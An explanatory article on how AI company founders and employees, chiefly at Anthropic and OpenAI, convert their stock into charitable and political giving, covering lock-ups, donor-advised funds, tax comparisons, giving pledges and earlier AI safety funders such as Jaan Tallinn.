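# How AI company insiders turn their stock into funding for safety work and advocacy, and whether it replaces speaking out

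## How does stock in an AI company become money for charities or campaigns?

Companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day) pay their founders and staff partly in stock. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

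Some insiders (current or former founders, executives or employees of AI companies) believe that the technology they work on could do enormous harm, or that their own employer is handling it badly. They can speak out, by criticising the company or the industry in public under their own names or by reporting wrongdoing to an authority. They can instead fund critics, by paying organisations, journalists or candidates who scrutinise AI companies or seek to restrain them. Some do both and many do neither. Whether funding critics replaces speaking out depends on which of three relationships the two have.

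Giving and speaking out are substitutes if they serve the same purpose and doing one makes a person feel less need to do the other. If two engineers are equally worried and equally rich, but only one has paid for a group that audits AI models, substitution predicts that the donor will speak out less, then speak out more if the group closes. Public dissent should also fall when giving gets easier, such as in the months after employees can first sell their shares.

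Giving and speaking out are complements if giving makes speaking out, by anyone, more likely or more effective. Donors should then criticize publicly more often than non-donors with the same worries, or an engineer's resignation letter should reach more people because researchers and lawyers funded by other insiders' donations took it up.

Crowding out means that giving makes someone less willing or able to criticise. A donor might feel that the gift has fulfilled their duty and stay quiet even if it achieves nothing, which distinguishes crowding out from substitution. Crowding out can also affect the recipient. For example, a watchdog may criticise a company less because the company's employees pay its salaries, which we wouldn't expect from either of the other relations.

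Counting how many donors also speak out will not show whether giving replaces speaking. The most worried insiders probably do more of both, which would produce a positive correlation even if every gift made its donor slightly quieter. Large shareholders can skew the count the other way, because they have the most to give and the most to lose from a falling share price. Comparing what a person or organisation did before and after the money moved gives better evidence.

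### From a grant to something one can sell

An AI company grants an employee stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. The grant vests in instalments, usually over four years. An employee who resigns in protest keeps the vested equity but forfeits the rest, even if they say nothing publicly.

While the company is private, vested shares are hard to sell or transfer. Forge, a marketplace for private companies' stock, handles trades only with the company's explicit approval, and its page on Anthropic records the company's warning against unapproved sales and transfers. Shareholders get cash mostly through tender offers, which are organised chances to sell some of their stock. Anthropic was working on one for its employees in February 2026, at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's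 *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Nine months later the listing valued the company at more than four times that. Newly issued shares account for part of the rise, but in hindsight, a donor who sold at the February price and gave away the cash would have given far less than one who waited.

Insiders also have to wait after a listing, because a lock-up bars them from selling or transferring most of their shares for a set period. Anthropic's initial public offering sold shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) points out that the prospectus let directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former staff and consultants, sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports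 that an earlier version of the filing limited that release to a tenth of the group's locked-up securities. Further batches of 303 million to 353 million shares each leave the lock-up on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. That brings the total released by early February to about 1.6 billion shares, out of some 15.5 billion under lock-up. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company publishes its 2026 results.

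*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the last lock-up restrictions can run to 180 days for most holders and 365 days for the seven co-founders, though some of the founders' shares become eligible for release at around 180 days. The lock-up covers gifts as well as sales. Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In the meantime, they are exposed to considerable price risk. The stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two sessions later.

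The listing came two weeks after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, too late for the locked-up stock to fund anything in them. The next nationwide federal elections are in 2028.

### Four destinations

Once shareholders are free to transfer their shares, they can sell them and donate the cash, or donate the shares directly. The recipient's legal type affects what the gift can fund.

An ordinary US charity, called a 501(c)(3) under the tax code, may do research, teaching and a limited amount of lobbying, but it may not take part in election campaigns. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and a public charity generally does not have to publish their names.

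A donor-advised fund, or DAF, is an account inside such a charity. The donor gives irrevocably, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, the charity that runs the account (the sponsoring organisation) has legal control of the money as soon as the donor contributes it, and the donor can only advise on how to use it. Sponsors nearly always follow the advice. They report the grants under their own name, so outsiders cannot tell from the filings which donor recommended which grant.

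Advocacy nonprofits usually take another form, the 501(c)(4), which may lobby without limit, do some election work and generally keep its donors' names private too. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not deductible, but they have one large tax advantage, which is that a holder who gives shares pays no capital gains tax on them. A holder who wants to give to a campaign gets no such relief. This distinction appears in a correction to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

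Election money comes in two kinds. Hard money goes directly to a candidate's campaign, which can spend it on staff, rallies or anything else it thinks will help it win. The law caps it at $3,500 per election, or $7,000 per candidate for someone who gives in both the primary and the general election. The other kind goes to a super PAC, which may raise and spend without limit but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. In practice it buys advertising without being able to check with the campaign that the message fits. Neither kind is tax-deductible. Both are publicly disclosed, and campaigns itemise donors once their gifts add up to $200. The filings give the donor's employer as well as the name, which is how Transformer could total the gifts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's employees. A campaign gift is therefore a little like speaking out, even if the donor doesn't want it to be, whereas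 a grant from a DAF can stay entirely private.

### Why money in a DAF cannot reach a campaign

Congress set the limits on donor-advised funds (DAFs) in 2006. Under the U.S. Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), a sponsor owes a 20% tax on any payment from a DAF to an individual, or to an organisation for a non-charitable purpose. A manager who knowingly approves such a payment also owes a 5% tax, up to $10,000. Payments to public charities and other DAFs are generally exempt.

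A 501(c)(4) can receive DAF money for a charitable project if the sponsor exercises "expenditure responsibility", which means checking how the recipient spends the grant and reporting on it. According to the Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds*, grants to non-charities need this supervision, while payments to individuals or for non-charitable purposes are prohibited.

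A 20% tax alone would not stop a rich and determined donor from funding an election campaign through a DAF, but the sponsor's ownership of the money does. The sponsor is a 501(c)(3), which puts its own tax exemption at risk if it pays for a campaign. A DAF can therefore finance a study of AI regulation or a charitable project at an advocacy group, but not a candidate or a super PAC. It also cannot pay a whistleblower's rent, because that would be a grant to an individual, or cover the donor's own legal bills after a dispute with an employer, because a separate 125% tax applies to any more-than-incidental benefit to the donor.

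The order of an insider's decisions therefore matters. Suppose an early employee moved half her shares into a DAF in 2024, when she thought technical research was the bottleneck. If she decides in 2028 that who sits in Congress matters most, she cannot spend that money on campaigns. She can redirect it from one laboratory to another, or from research to public education, but she cannot take it back. Early charitable commitments thus favour research and education over electoral politics, even among donors who would later have preferred politics.

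This rule has a limited effect because it covers only the money in the DAF, and donors can spend the rest of their money as they like. An employee whose charitable giving is already settled may feel free to spend more of her salary on candidates. Some groups also run both a charity and an advocacy arm, so a DAF grant to the research side lets them raise other money for lobbying.

### A million dollars, four ways

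Taxes create the same incentive. Suppose an unmarried Californian has $1 million of company shares that cost her almost nothing and that she has held for more than a year. She also has $4 million of other income that year from salary and newly delivered stock, which is high but plausible for a senior employee in the year her company goes public.

If she sells, the federal government takes 20% of the gain plus a 3.8% tax on investment income. For a single filer in 2026, the 20% rate applies above $545,500 of taxable income (IRS, *Rev. Proc. 2025-32*, 2025). California taxes capital gains at the same rates as other income, according to AARP. Its top rate is 12.3%, plus 1% on income over $1 million (Parys and Avila, *California State Income Tax Guide for 2026*). The total is 37.1%, which matches the figure in GainsCalc's *California capital gains tax* (2026). She pays $371,000 in tax and keeps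 $629,000.

Two federal rules that took effect in 2026 reduce the tax she saves by giving to charity. She can deduct only the part of her giving that exceeds 0.5% of her income, according to the law firm Fredrikson's *Giving With Limits*. Each dollar she deducts saves her only 35 cents, even though she pays 37% on her top dollar of ordinary income, based on the calculation in the Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026). Older rules still limit her deductions in one year to 60% of her income for cash gifts to public charities and 30% for gifts of appreciated stock, but her income is large enough that neither limit affects her.

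| Route | Recipient gets | Federal deduction saves her | Her cost per dollar delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Sell, pay the tax, give the cash to a charity | $629,000 | $211,400 | $0.66 |
| (b) Give the shares to a DAF | $1,000,000 | $343,000 | $0.29 |
| (c) Give the shares to a 501(c)(4) | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0.63 |
| (d) Sell, pay the tax, give the cash to campaigns or a super PAC | $629,000 | $0 | $1.00 |

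The last column is based on what she could have kept by selling the shares for herself, which is $629,000 after tax. If she gives them to a DAF instead, the deduction saves her $343,000, so the gift costs her $286,000 and puts $1 million in the fund. A dollar for a campaign costs her three and a half times as much as a dollar in a DAF.

Comparing (a) and (c) shows that shares given to an advocacy group, with no deduction, cost her slightly less per dollar delivered than cash given to a charity after a sale. For stock like hers, avoiding the tax on the gain is worth more than the deduction, though the advocacy group may owe some tax of its own if it spends the gain on elections. She cannot get the same advantage by giving shares to a campaign, because federal law treats a gift of appreciated stock to a political organisation as a sale by the donor. Hard money is also capped. To give $629,000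 in direct contributions, she would have to give the maximum to 89 candidates and the remainder to another, whereas one super PAC could take all of it.

California's deduction, which the table leaves out, makes the charitable routes cheaper still. According to Spidell's *Governor signs conformity bill*, California will not adopt any of the 2025 federal changes, so neither the 0.5% floor nor the 35-cent limit applies there. The state deduction is worth at most 13.3 cents per dollar, and she would get somewhat less because the state reduces high earners' deductions.

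These numbers fit founders and early employees, who got their shares when the company was worth little, but they fit later staff badly. Someone with restricted stock units pays ordinary income tax on the full value when the shares arrive, and capital gains tax only on growth after that. If they give the shares away soon after, there is hardly any gain to shelter, and a campaign dollar costs only about one and a half times as much as a DAF dollar. Income also limits how much a donor can deduct. An employee who earns $500,000 a year and gives $1 million of stock can deduct only $150,000 of it in the first year, and would probably never deduct it all, even with five more years to use the rest. Giving to charity is still cheaper than giving to a campaign for both kinds of employee, and a matching programme like Anthropic's, in which the employer adds its own stock to what an employee donates,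 makes it cheaper again.

### How long the money can wait

A DAF is thus the natural first place for a worried insider to put appreciated stock. The money can then stay there for a long time, because a DAF has no payout deadline. A private foundation, the kind of charity that a single family or company usually funds and controls, must distribute about 5% of its assets each year.

In *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (2026), Nick Allardice, head of GiveDirectly, and David Goldberg, head of Founders Pledge, argue against this arrangement with AI wealth specifically in mind. They write that American DAFs hold over $300 billion but pay out only around a quarter of their assets a year, and that a substantial part of that goes to other DAFs rather than to working charities. They blame incentives more than people. The donor gets the deduction on the day of the gift, so she is under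 no pressure to decide where the money should go. The sponsor typically earns fees on the assets it holds, so it gains nothing by paying them out. Fidelity Charitable, a DAF sponsor, took in nearly $16 billion in 2024, more than any other American charity.

The sponsors' best defence rests on the same figure, since a quarter a year is five times what the law requires of a foundation. With no investment returns, an account paying out at that rate would distribute half of the original gift in about two and a half years, while a foundation paying the minimum would take more than thirteen. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a DAF provider that partners with Anthropic, adds that this generation of donors is different. He told Pollard that people who work in AI already see its effects and are giving now.

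Both sides have an interest here, since GiveDirectly depends on grants and Daffy on accounts. The figures support the sponsors' claim that DAFs as a group are not hoarding by the standard Congress set for foundations. But an average payout of a quarter could include many active accounts and many dormant ones, and reformers want to reach the dormant ones. Transfers between DAFs also inflate the average by an amount that Allardice and Goldberg do not give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, partly shares Nash's prediction. He told Pollard that the sense of peril around AI ought to make these donors more urgent than their predecessors, but also that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Most of Anthropic's employees have not yet had the chance to try. A donor who expects the decisive years for AI to come soon has more reason than most to care whether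 a grant goes out in 2027 or 2037.

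## What have founders and employees promised, and what binds them to it?

Most of the stock that AI insiders have promised has not yet reached a donor-advised fund (DAF). Anthropic's seven co-founders have made the largest promise. Anthropic's employees have also pledged stock, and the company has offered to add more. OpenAI's employees have donated during the brief periods when OpenAI allowed it.

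### The founders' 80%

Anthropic says its founders made their pledge in 2021, when the company was starting and its shares were worth very little. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) describes a public letter from January 2026 in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave his reasons. Amodei feared a concentration of wealth that "will break society". He wrote that rich people have an obligation to help solve the problem, and that he was saddened that so many of them, especially in technology, dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. This argument about inequality would support cash transfers at least as well as it would support paying people to monitor AI companies.

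Forbes put each founder's fortune at $3.7 billion that month, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. By October the seven held about $99 billion of stock at the latest private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Each had about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). At the listing price of $83, four-fifths of those shares are worth $112 billion. The pledge's value grew more than fivefold in ten months, although no one pledged more. It could also shrink, because each $1 change in the share price raises or lowers it by about $1.35 billion.

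The founders' pledges are not legally binding. In the listing documents, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the timing, amounts and recipients are undecided, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*. A founder could give the money to causes unrelated to AI safety, or decide to keep it.

The wording is weak evidence that the founders are having second thoughts. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its founders' obligations accurately, and a founder who intends to give has no obligation until he signs something. The founders' failure to make a firmer commitment before the listing, when they could have, is stronger evidence. Pollard reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic, moved their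 stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. If the founders had done the same with even a tenth of their shares, they could not now take that tenth back. They may have had good reasons to wait, such as keeping the option of funding election campaigns.

Fear of losing control of the company is probably not one of those reasons. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, describes a single special share that belongs to a company the founders own together. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and it has no economic value. The founders can therefore give away ordinary stock and still outvote everyone else on those matters. (They do not choose most of the board. An independent trust does that, through another special class of share.)

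The pledge is so large that even founders who wanted to give quickly would have to spread their gifts over years. Four-fifths of the founders' stock is about 1.35 billion shares, while the entire base offering in November was 980 million. If charities received all the pledged shares at once and tried to sell them, they would push down the price and reduce the value of their own gifts.

The founders already have some cash, however. Each sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million, giving the seven nearly $2 billion between them before tax. The lock-up still covers the rest of their stock. The first large gift may go to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on CNBC on 20 November that one co-founder would donate to it within weeks. He did not name the founder or the sum, and Faisal notes that it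 is unclear whether the gift would count towards the 80%.

### Anthropic's staff and the company match

Anthropic matches its employees' stock donations, an incentive that its founders' pledge lacks. Early hires could get a three-to-one match, according to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Field, in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, reports that newer employees get one to one, and that by November 2025 Anthropic's careers page limited the match to 25% of an employee's equity grant. So if an early employee gives 1,000 shares, charities receive 4,000. A newer employee with a grant of 10,000 shares can have up to 2,500 donated shares matched, in which case charities receive 5,000.

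By the company's count, about half of its staff take part. TechCrunch estimated that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matches at $95 a share. If the participants are all current employees, the pledges average nearly $9 million per person. That average is surely misleading, though, because the two totals imply that most of the stock comes from people who joined early. They amount to a match of 2.3 shares for every share pledged. If every pledge is matched either three-to-one or one-to-one, about 65% of the pledged stock must be on the older three-to-one terms.

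Donors can't take back shares they have given to a charity or a donor-advised fund (DAF). Most of the pledged stock has not been transferred yet, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic recorded $541 million of expenses for the donation match in 2025, about 4% of its operating costs. This figure comes from Anthropic's S-1, as reported in *Five Percent, If* (Token Runner, 2026), an explainer that compares the company's announcements with its filing. (Token Runner discloses that it is built with Claude.) A company records an expense when it hands something over or comes to owe it, so some of the match has gone beyond a promise, and the expense is better evidence than a count of pledges.

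Even where nothing else holds an employee to a pledge, the match gives her a strong reason to keep it if she cares at all about the causes she meant to support. An early employee who keeps 1,000 shares for herself takes 4,000 away from those causes, because they lose the matching shares too.

The company makes its matching contributions in Class N stock, which has no votes. These shares generally convert to ordinary voting shares when the holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated third party. A charity that holds its matched stock therefore benefits from its economic value without gaining a shareholder's influence. Charities will not have to think about this until the lock-up loosens in spring 2027.

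### OpenAI's closed window

OpenAI's employees have had to wait longer to donate equity, with less idea of when they could. The company ran donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped. Around the time of a tender offer in early 2024, it told employees to expect another round soon, then put it on hold indefinitely. It reopened donations in November 2025, after closing a very large funding round and finishing the restructuring of its for-profit business. A source told Field, who saw the company's memo, that the delay lasted about 18 months. The source found this especially concerning because OpenAI had used the chance to donate equity to attract recruits.

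OpenAI gave would-be donors much less time than the minimum of 20 business days that US rules require for a tender offer, while strongly recommending that they consult a tax or financial adviser first. Some people found it hard to take part, and some had fewer units left to donate because they had not known the round was coming.

In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former employees sell units at about $430 each. When it allowed donations the next month, a unit was worth about $483. An employee who had given up on donating her units and sold them in October, planning to give away the cash, received 11% less per unit than the November value and would also owe tax on the gain.

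More than 600 people made a total of $6.6 billion in the October sale, The Currency reports, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. Some sellers put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds (DAFs). That was generous, but it also made financial sense for anyone who had reached the cap, since they could not sell more stock that month but could at least get a tax deduction by donating it.

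A private company decides when its employees may donate their stock. It may have reasons for restricting donations other than to keep money from its critics. Private companies limit transfers to control who owns their stock, and OpenAI was renegotiating its whole structure with two state attorneys general for much of this period. Whatever the motive, between the 2022 round and November 2025 an employee who wanted to fund a watchdog could use only her salary, her savings or the proceeds of a sale that OpenAI had organised. An employer that runs a donation round also learns who donates and how much, although it cannot see where a donor-advised fund later sends the money.

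The closed years allow a rough check on whether donating stock replaces speaking out. If it does, OpenAI's staff should have dissented publicly more often before November 2025 than after it. But the October sale made many of them rich at almost the same time, so their wealth could instead explain any change.

After a stock market listing, the employer loses most of this power once the lock-up ends. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta have for years been able to give vested stock without waiting for a donation round, because the shares of Alphabet (DeepMind's parent) and Meta trade publicly.

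### Personal money and company money

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. That figure combines stock owned by founders and employees with stock owned by the company, a distinction that matters to anyone who hopes the money will fund criticism.

The newest commitment is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced on 18 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund starts with 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, Anthropic reported in its S-1 that it had already contributed the 846,840,960 shares. Token Runner found no mention of a stockholder vote in the S-1.

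Anthropic's board may, but does not have to, add up to 2% of the company's stock to the Fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the listing price. The first three milestones are $124.50, about $187 and about $280. To reach one, the stock must close above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and its ten-day average just before the new shares are issued must also be above it. The stock closed at $87.64 on 23 November, so it would have to rise 42% and stay there for more than four months to reach the first milestone.

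Anthropic still controls the shares "committed" to the Fund. The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, a form Anthropic chose over a 501(c)(3) to keep its options open. Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure, the board itself decides what the Fund pays for. While the Fund holds the shares, Anthropic does not count them as outstanding in its accounts. They become charity only when the Fund gives them, or the money from selling them, to somebody else.

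The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is also institutional money rather than a personal donation, but the foundation is a nonprofit that sits above the company. It holds 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. Olson valued the stake at about $130 billion in October 2026, while *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) put it at about $220 billion in May of that year. These figures imply that OpenAI as a whole is worth $500 billion and about $850 billion, respectively. Olson's figure looks out of date, because Fore had already valued OpenAI at $750 billion in January.

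The figures below value the Anthropic pledges at the listing price of $83 a share. The staff and match figures are TechCrunch's estimates, scaled down from $95 a share.

| Promise | Value | Whose stock | Who chooses the recipients | What binds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | $112 billion | The founders' | Each founder | Reputation only |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | The employees' | Each employee | Final once the shares reach a charity or DAF |
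| Company match | $46 billion | Anthropic's | Follows the employee's gift | Anthropic's terms, and the employee actually giving |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic's | Anthropic's board, for now | Shares already set aside, in a subsidiary that Anthropic owns |

The total is about $248 billion, or nearly 18% of the company, which is close to Anthropic's "roughly 20%". Slightly more than half is personal money. The founders supply 85% of that, and the thousands of other employees supply about $20 billion, or 8% of the total. With the match, those employees could direct more than three times what they put in.

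### Where $37 billion a year comes from

Nan Ransohoff, who runs public goods work at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known attempt to estimate how much such promises would yield each year. Her May 2026 essay put new giving from AI wealth at $37 billion to $100 billion a year. The higher figure would be about a sixth of what Americans give annually, according to *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth*. The calculation, which Pollard describes as napkin math, uses two numbers, a pool of charitable capital and the share of it that donors spend each year.

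Ransohoff's pool includes the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion, the 80% of their wealth that Anthropic's founders have pledged, and donations from Anthropic's staff, plus the company's match. About 10% of the pool is given away each year, according to a contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. At that rate, giving $37 billion a year implies a pool of about $370 billion, and giving $100 billion a year would need $1 trillion.

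If that reading is right, the OpenAI Foundation accounts for three-fifths of the lower estimate, and no individual insider has any say over that part as a donor. Anthropic pledges and matching cover most of the remaining $150 billion or so. At the company's last private price before the listing, the founders' pledge was worth $79 billion, staff pledges about $14 billion and the match about $33 billion. Individuals' own stock would therefore make up between a quarter and a third of the pool, or $9 billion to $12 billion of the $37 billion a year, nearly all of it from seven people.

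The size of the pool has held up well. Anthropic listed above its last private price, and the Public Benefit Fund was created after Ransohoff wrote. With the November values from the table and her figure for the OpenAI Foundation, the pool comes to about $470 billion.

The rate is much less certain. The contributor to Asterisk points out that in two earlier waves of concentrated wealth, the rich gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year, despite public campaigns to get them to give more. That rate isn't directly comparable to Ransohoff's 10%, because it is a share of everything rich people own, while hers is a share of money already meant for charity. *Reflections* treats the OpenAI Foundation as a private foundation, which would have to pay out 5% a year, or $11 billion. If the Anthropic donors give at the same rate as the rich in general, they would add $2 billion to $3 billion, for a total of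 about $14 billion a year, well under half of the lower estimate. The same contributor thinks Ransohoff's estimate could also be far too low, since it depends so heavily on what AI companies end up being worth.

People who advise donors or give money away for a living have mostly been sceptical. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by a consultant to philanthropists, recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's donations, and predicts that this wave will change less than people think. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?* (2026), Hughes-Smith, a grantmaker at the Mulago Foundation, would not "bet the farm" on the numbers but expects a lot of new money by any measure, and worries more about whether charities can absorb it.

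### Do rich people keep such promises?

The Giving Pledge is the obvious precedent. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010 to persuade very rich people to promise most of their wealth to charity. Like the Anthropic founders' promise, it is public and has no legal force. Its signers include the heads of two other AI companies, xAI founder Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

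Critics complain that most signers of the Giving Pledge have not yet followed through, Fore reports. Some peers have urged signers to abandon it. The investor Peter Thiel reportedly encouraged Musk to do so, on the grounds that Gates would otherwise steer the money to left-wing nonprofits. In fairness to signers, the pledge lets people give in their wills, so a healthy fifty-year-old who has given away very little has not broken it, and nobody will know for decades whether he will keep it. That delay is a problem for anyone worried about AI, because a bequest in 2060 would fulfil the pledge but come too late to fund oversight in 2028.

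The Anthropic founders' pledge also has no deadline. Suppose the founders give away a fixed fraction of their remaining shares each year. At 1.5%, the top of the historical range, they would need 106 years to give away 80%. At Ransohoff's 10%, they would need about 15 years, and at 25%, the rate at which DAFs as a group pay out, under six. All three rates are consistent with the pledge. Because the calculation counts shares, a rising price does not change these times, but it could easily make a founder giving at the slowest rate richer every year, even after giving away billions.

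There are reasons to expect better from Anthropic's founders. In 2010, long before he was rich, Amodei wrote about his own donations on the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, recalls that as doctoral students he and Amodei spent a car journey discussing which charities do the most good. Unlike most Giving Pledge signers, who were already very rich when they signed, Anthropic's founders first made their promise when they had little to give. They repeated it publicly when each of them was worth billions.

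But it is easy to promise 80% of your stock when it is worth almost nothing. Keeping the promise would cost each founder about $16 billion at the listing price, and a sincere interest in charity in graduate school is only modest evidence of what someone will do with that much money. The most useful evidence will be how much stock the founders irrevocably transfer in the first year or two after the lock-up ends. There is more reason to expect employees to give, mainly because the match rewards them for giving, while a founder who delays forfeits nothing.

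### How much of it is for AI safety?

None of the promises in the table reserves a share for AI safety. The founders have not chosen recipients, and each employee will decide separately. Many employees may well favour safety research, but that is a guess.

Faisal lists $400 million with a stated purpose, none of it for outside groups that test AI models or scrutinise the companies that build them. Of that, $200 million is to study AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million is for Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million is going through a DAF to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. When Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund, it counted safety and interpretability research among the work it does inside the company. Its main example of what the Fund might do was to help workers displaced by AI.

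Groups working on other causes have also started to prepare. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has raised investment for a supply chain of cheap mobile phones to reach many more people. Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expects other donors to bring much more money to such work. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that researches wild animal welfare, told Pollard that he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animals and has already been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees.

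Even a small share would matter, though. One per cent of the $248 billion is about $2.5 billion, compared with the more than $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

Where that one per cent came from would matter as much as its size. Anthropic's board controls the Public Benefit Fund for now, so the Fund would be a surprising source of money for people who want to restrain Anthropic. The company has also ruled out using the Fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, although it did not repeat that promise in the S-1. The founders run the company, and each would still own a fifth of their present stake after giving the rest away. An outside critic's best chance is probably with the employees, who could direct about $66 billion with the match included. There are thousands of them, so a watchdog that offends most of them can still find a few who want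 to fund it.

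## How did earlier technology fortunes pay for AI safety work?

Until AI companies' staff had stock worth giving, a handful of people who had got rich elsewhere paid for most AI safety work. Jaan Tallinn's money came from Skype, Dustin Moskovitz's from Facebook, Elon Musk's from PayPal, Tesla and SpaceX, and Vitalik Buterin's and Sam Bankman-Fried's from cryptocurrency. None of them had to wait for an AI company to open a donation round. But most of them also put money into AI companies, as donors or investors, so they were not purely outsiders paying for scrutiny.

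### First research, then a laboratory

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a small nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded to reduce risks from powerful technologies. The institute used the money for an open grant competition in AI safety research, and that summer it chose 37 projects, mostly at universities. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna helped give the institute another $1 million, according to Forbes' *Inside a Billionaire Couple's Plan*.

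Much larger gifts soon went to an AI developer. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit at the end of 2015 and gave it roughly $40 million over the next few years. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, added $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the couple's grantmaking organisation, Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, Fortune (2025) reports. (He now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.)

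OpenAI thus received about six times as much from these donors as the research competition did. The donors hoped that a nonprofit lab with safety as its purpose would do better than anyone else who might build the technology. They got no shares, and their influence didn't last. Musk left the board in 2018, founded a rival, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. Some of the people whose gifts helped start OpenAI now help fund scrutiny of it.

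The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent about half of all its tokens to Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, without asking him. In May 2021 he gave some of them to the Future of Life Institute, which valued the gift at about $665 million, more than sixty times Musk's grant. With that much money, the institute didn't have to please its next donor. In March 2023 it organised the open letter, which Musk signed, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models.

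### Tallinn's yearly pledge

Tallinn has given more steadily and made pledges that anyone could check. In 2020 he pledged to fund at least 20,000 ether (Ethereum's currency) worth of grants annually for five years, valued at each year's lowest price. That price was $2,100 in 2024, so he owed $42 million. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (2025), he reported $51 million of grants for that year, plus $2 million for administration and software.

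Tallinn's pledge had no more legal force than the one Anthropic's founders have made, but it had a formula, an annual deadline and published results. If he had fallen short in 2022, people would have known by 2023. Using the year's lowest price protected him from having to give more than he could afford after a crash. The Anthropic founders could adopt something similar and still choose the recipients.

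Roughly half of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he has financed since 2019. Its recipients include critics of AI companies. In 2025 the fund recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracks how well AI companies follow good safety practices, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports AI company employees who are considering raising concerns. The fund also offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million to whoever gets frontier laboratories to inspect each other's security before they deploy new models. Tallinn is providing at least the first $5 million.

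The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* also lists him as a supporter of a research fund of over $10 million, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### How the fund divides the money

Most foundations either let staff choose grants or have a committee agree on them, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method it calls the S-Process, which doesn't require agreement. Applicants usually must first win a small advance grant from one of a group of people whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust. Several assessors then study the applications. In 2025 there were twelve, with six in a main group, three focusing on freedom and three on fairness, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

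For each applicant, an assessor states the value of the first dollar, *a*, and the amount of funding, *z*, at which another dollar would do no good. In the simplest case, the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line between those two points, so after *x* dollars the next one is worth *a*(1 − *x*/*z*). Assessors can also use a curve if they think the first few hundred thousand dollars matter much more than the rest.

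Suppose an assessor has $600,000 to allocate. She values the first dollar to a watchdog at 10, falling steadily to zero at $1 million, and the first dollar to a research group at 6, falling steadily to zero at $500,000. The algorithm allocates the money in small steps, each time to the applicant with the higher value for the next dollar. The watchdog gets the first $400,000, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6, equal to the research group's first. The algorithm then splits the last $200,000, with about $109,000 going to the watchdog and $91,000 to the research group, to keep their next-dollar values equal.

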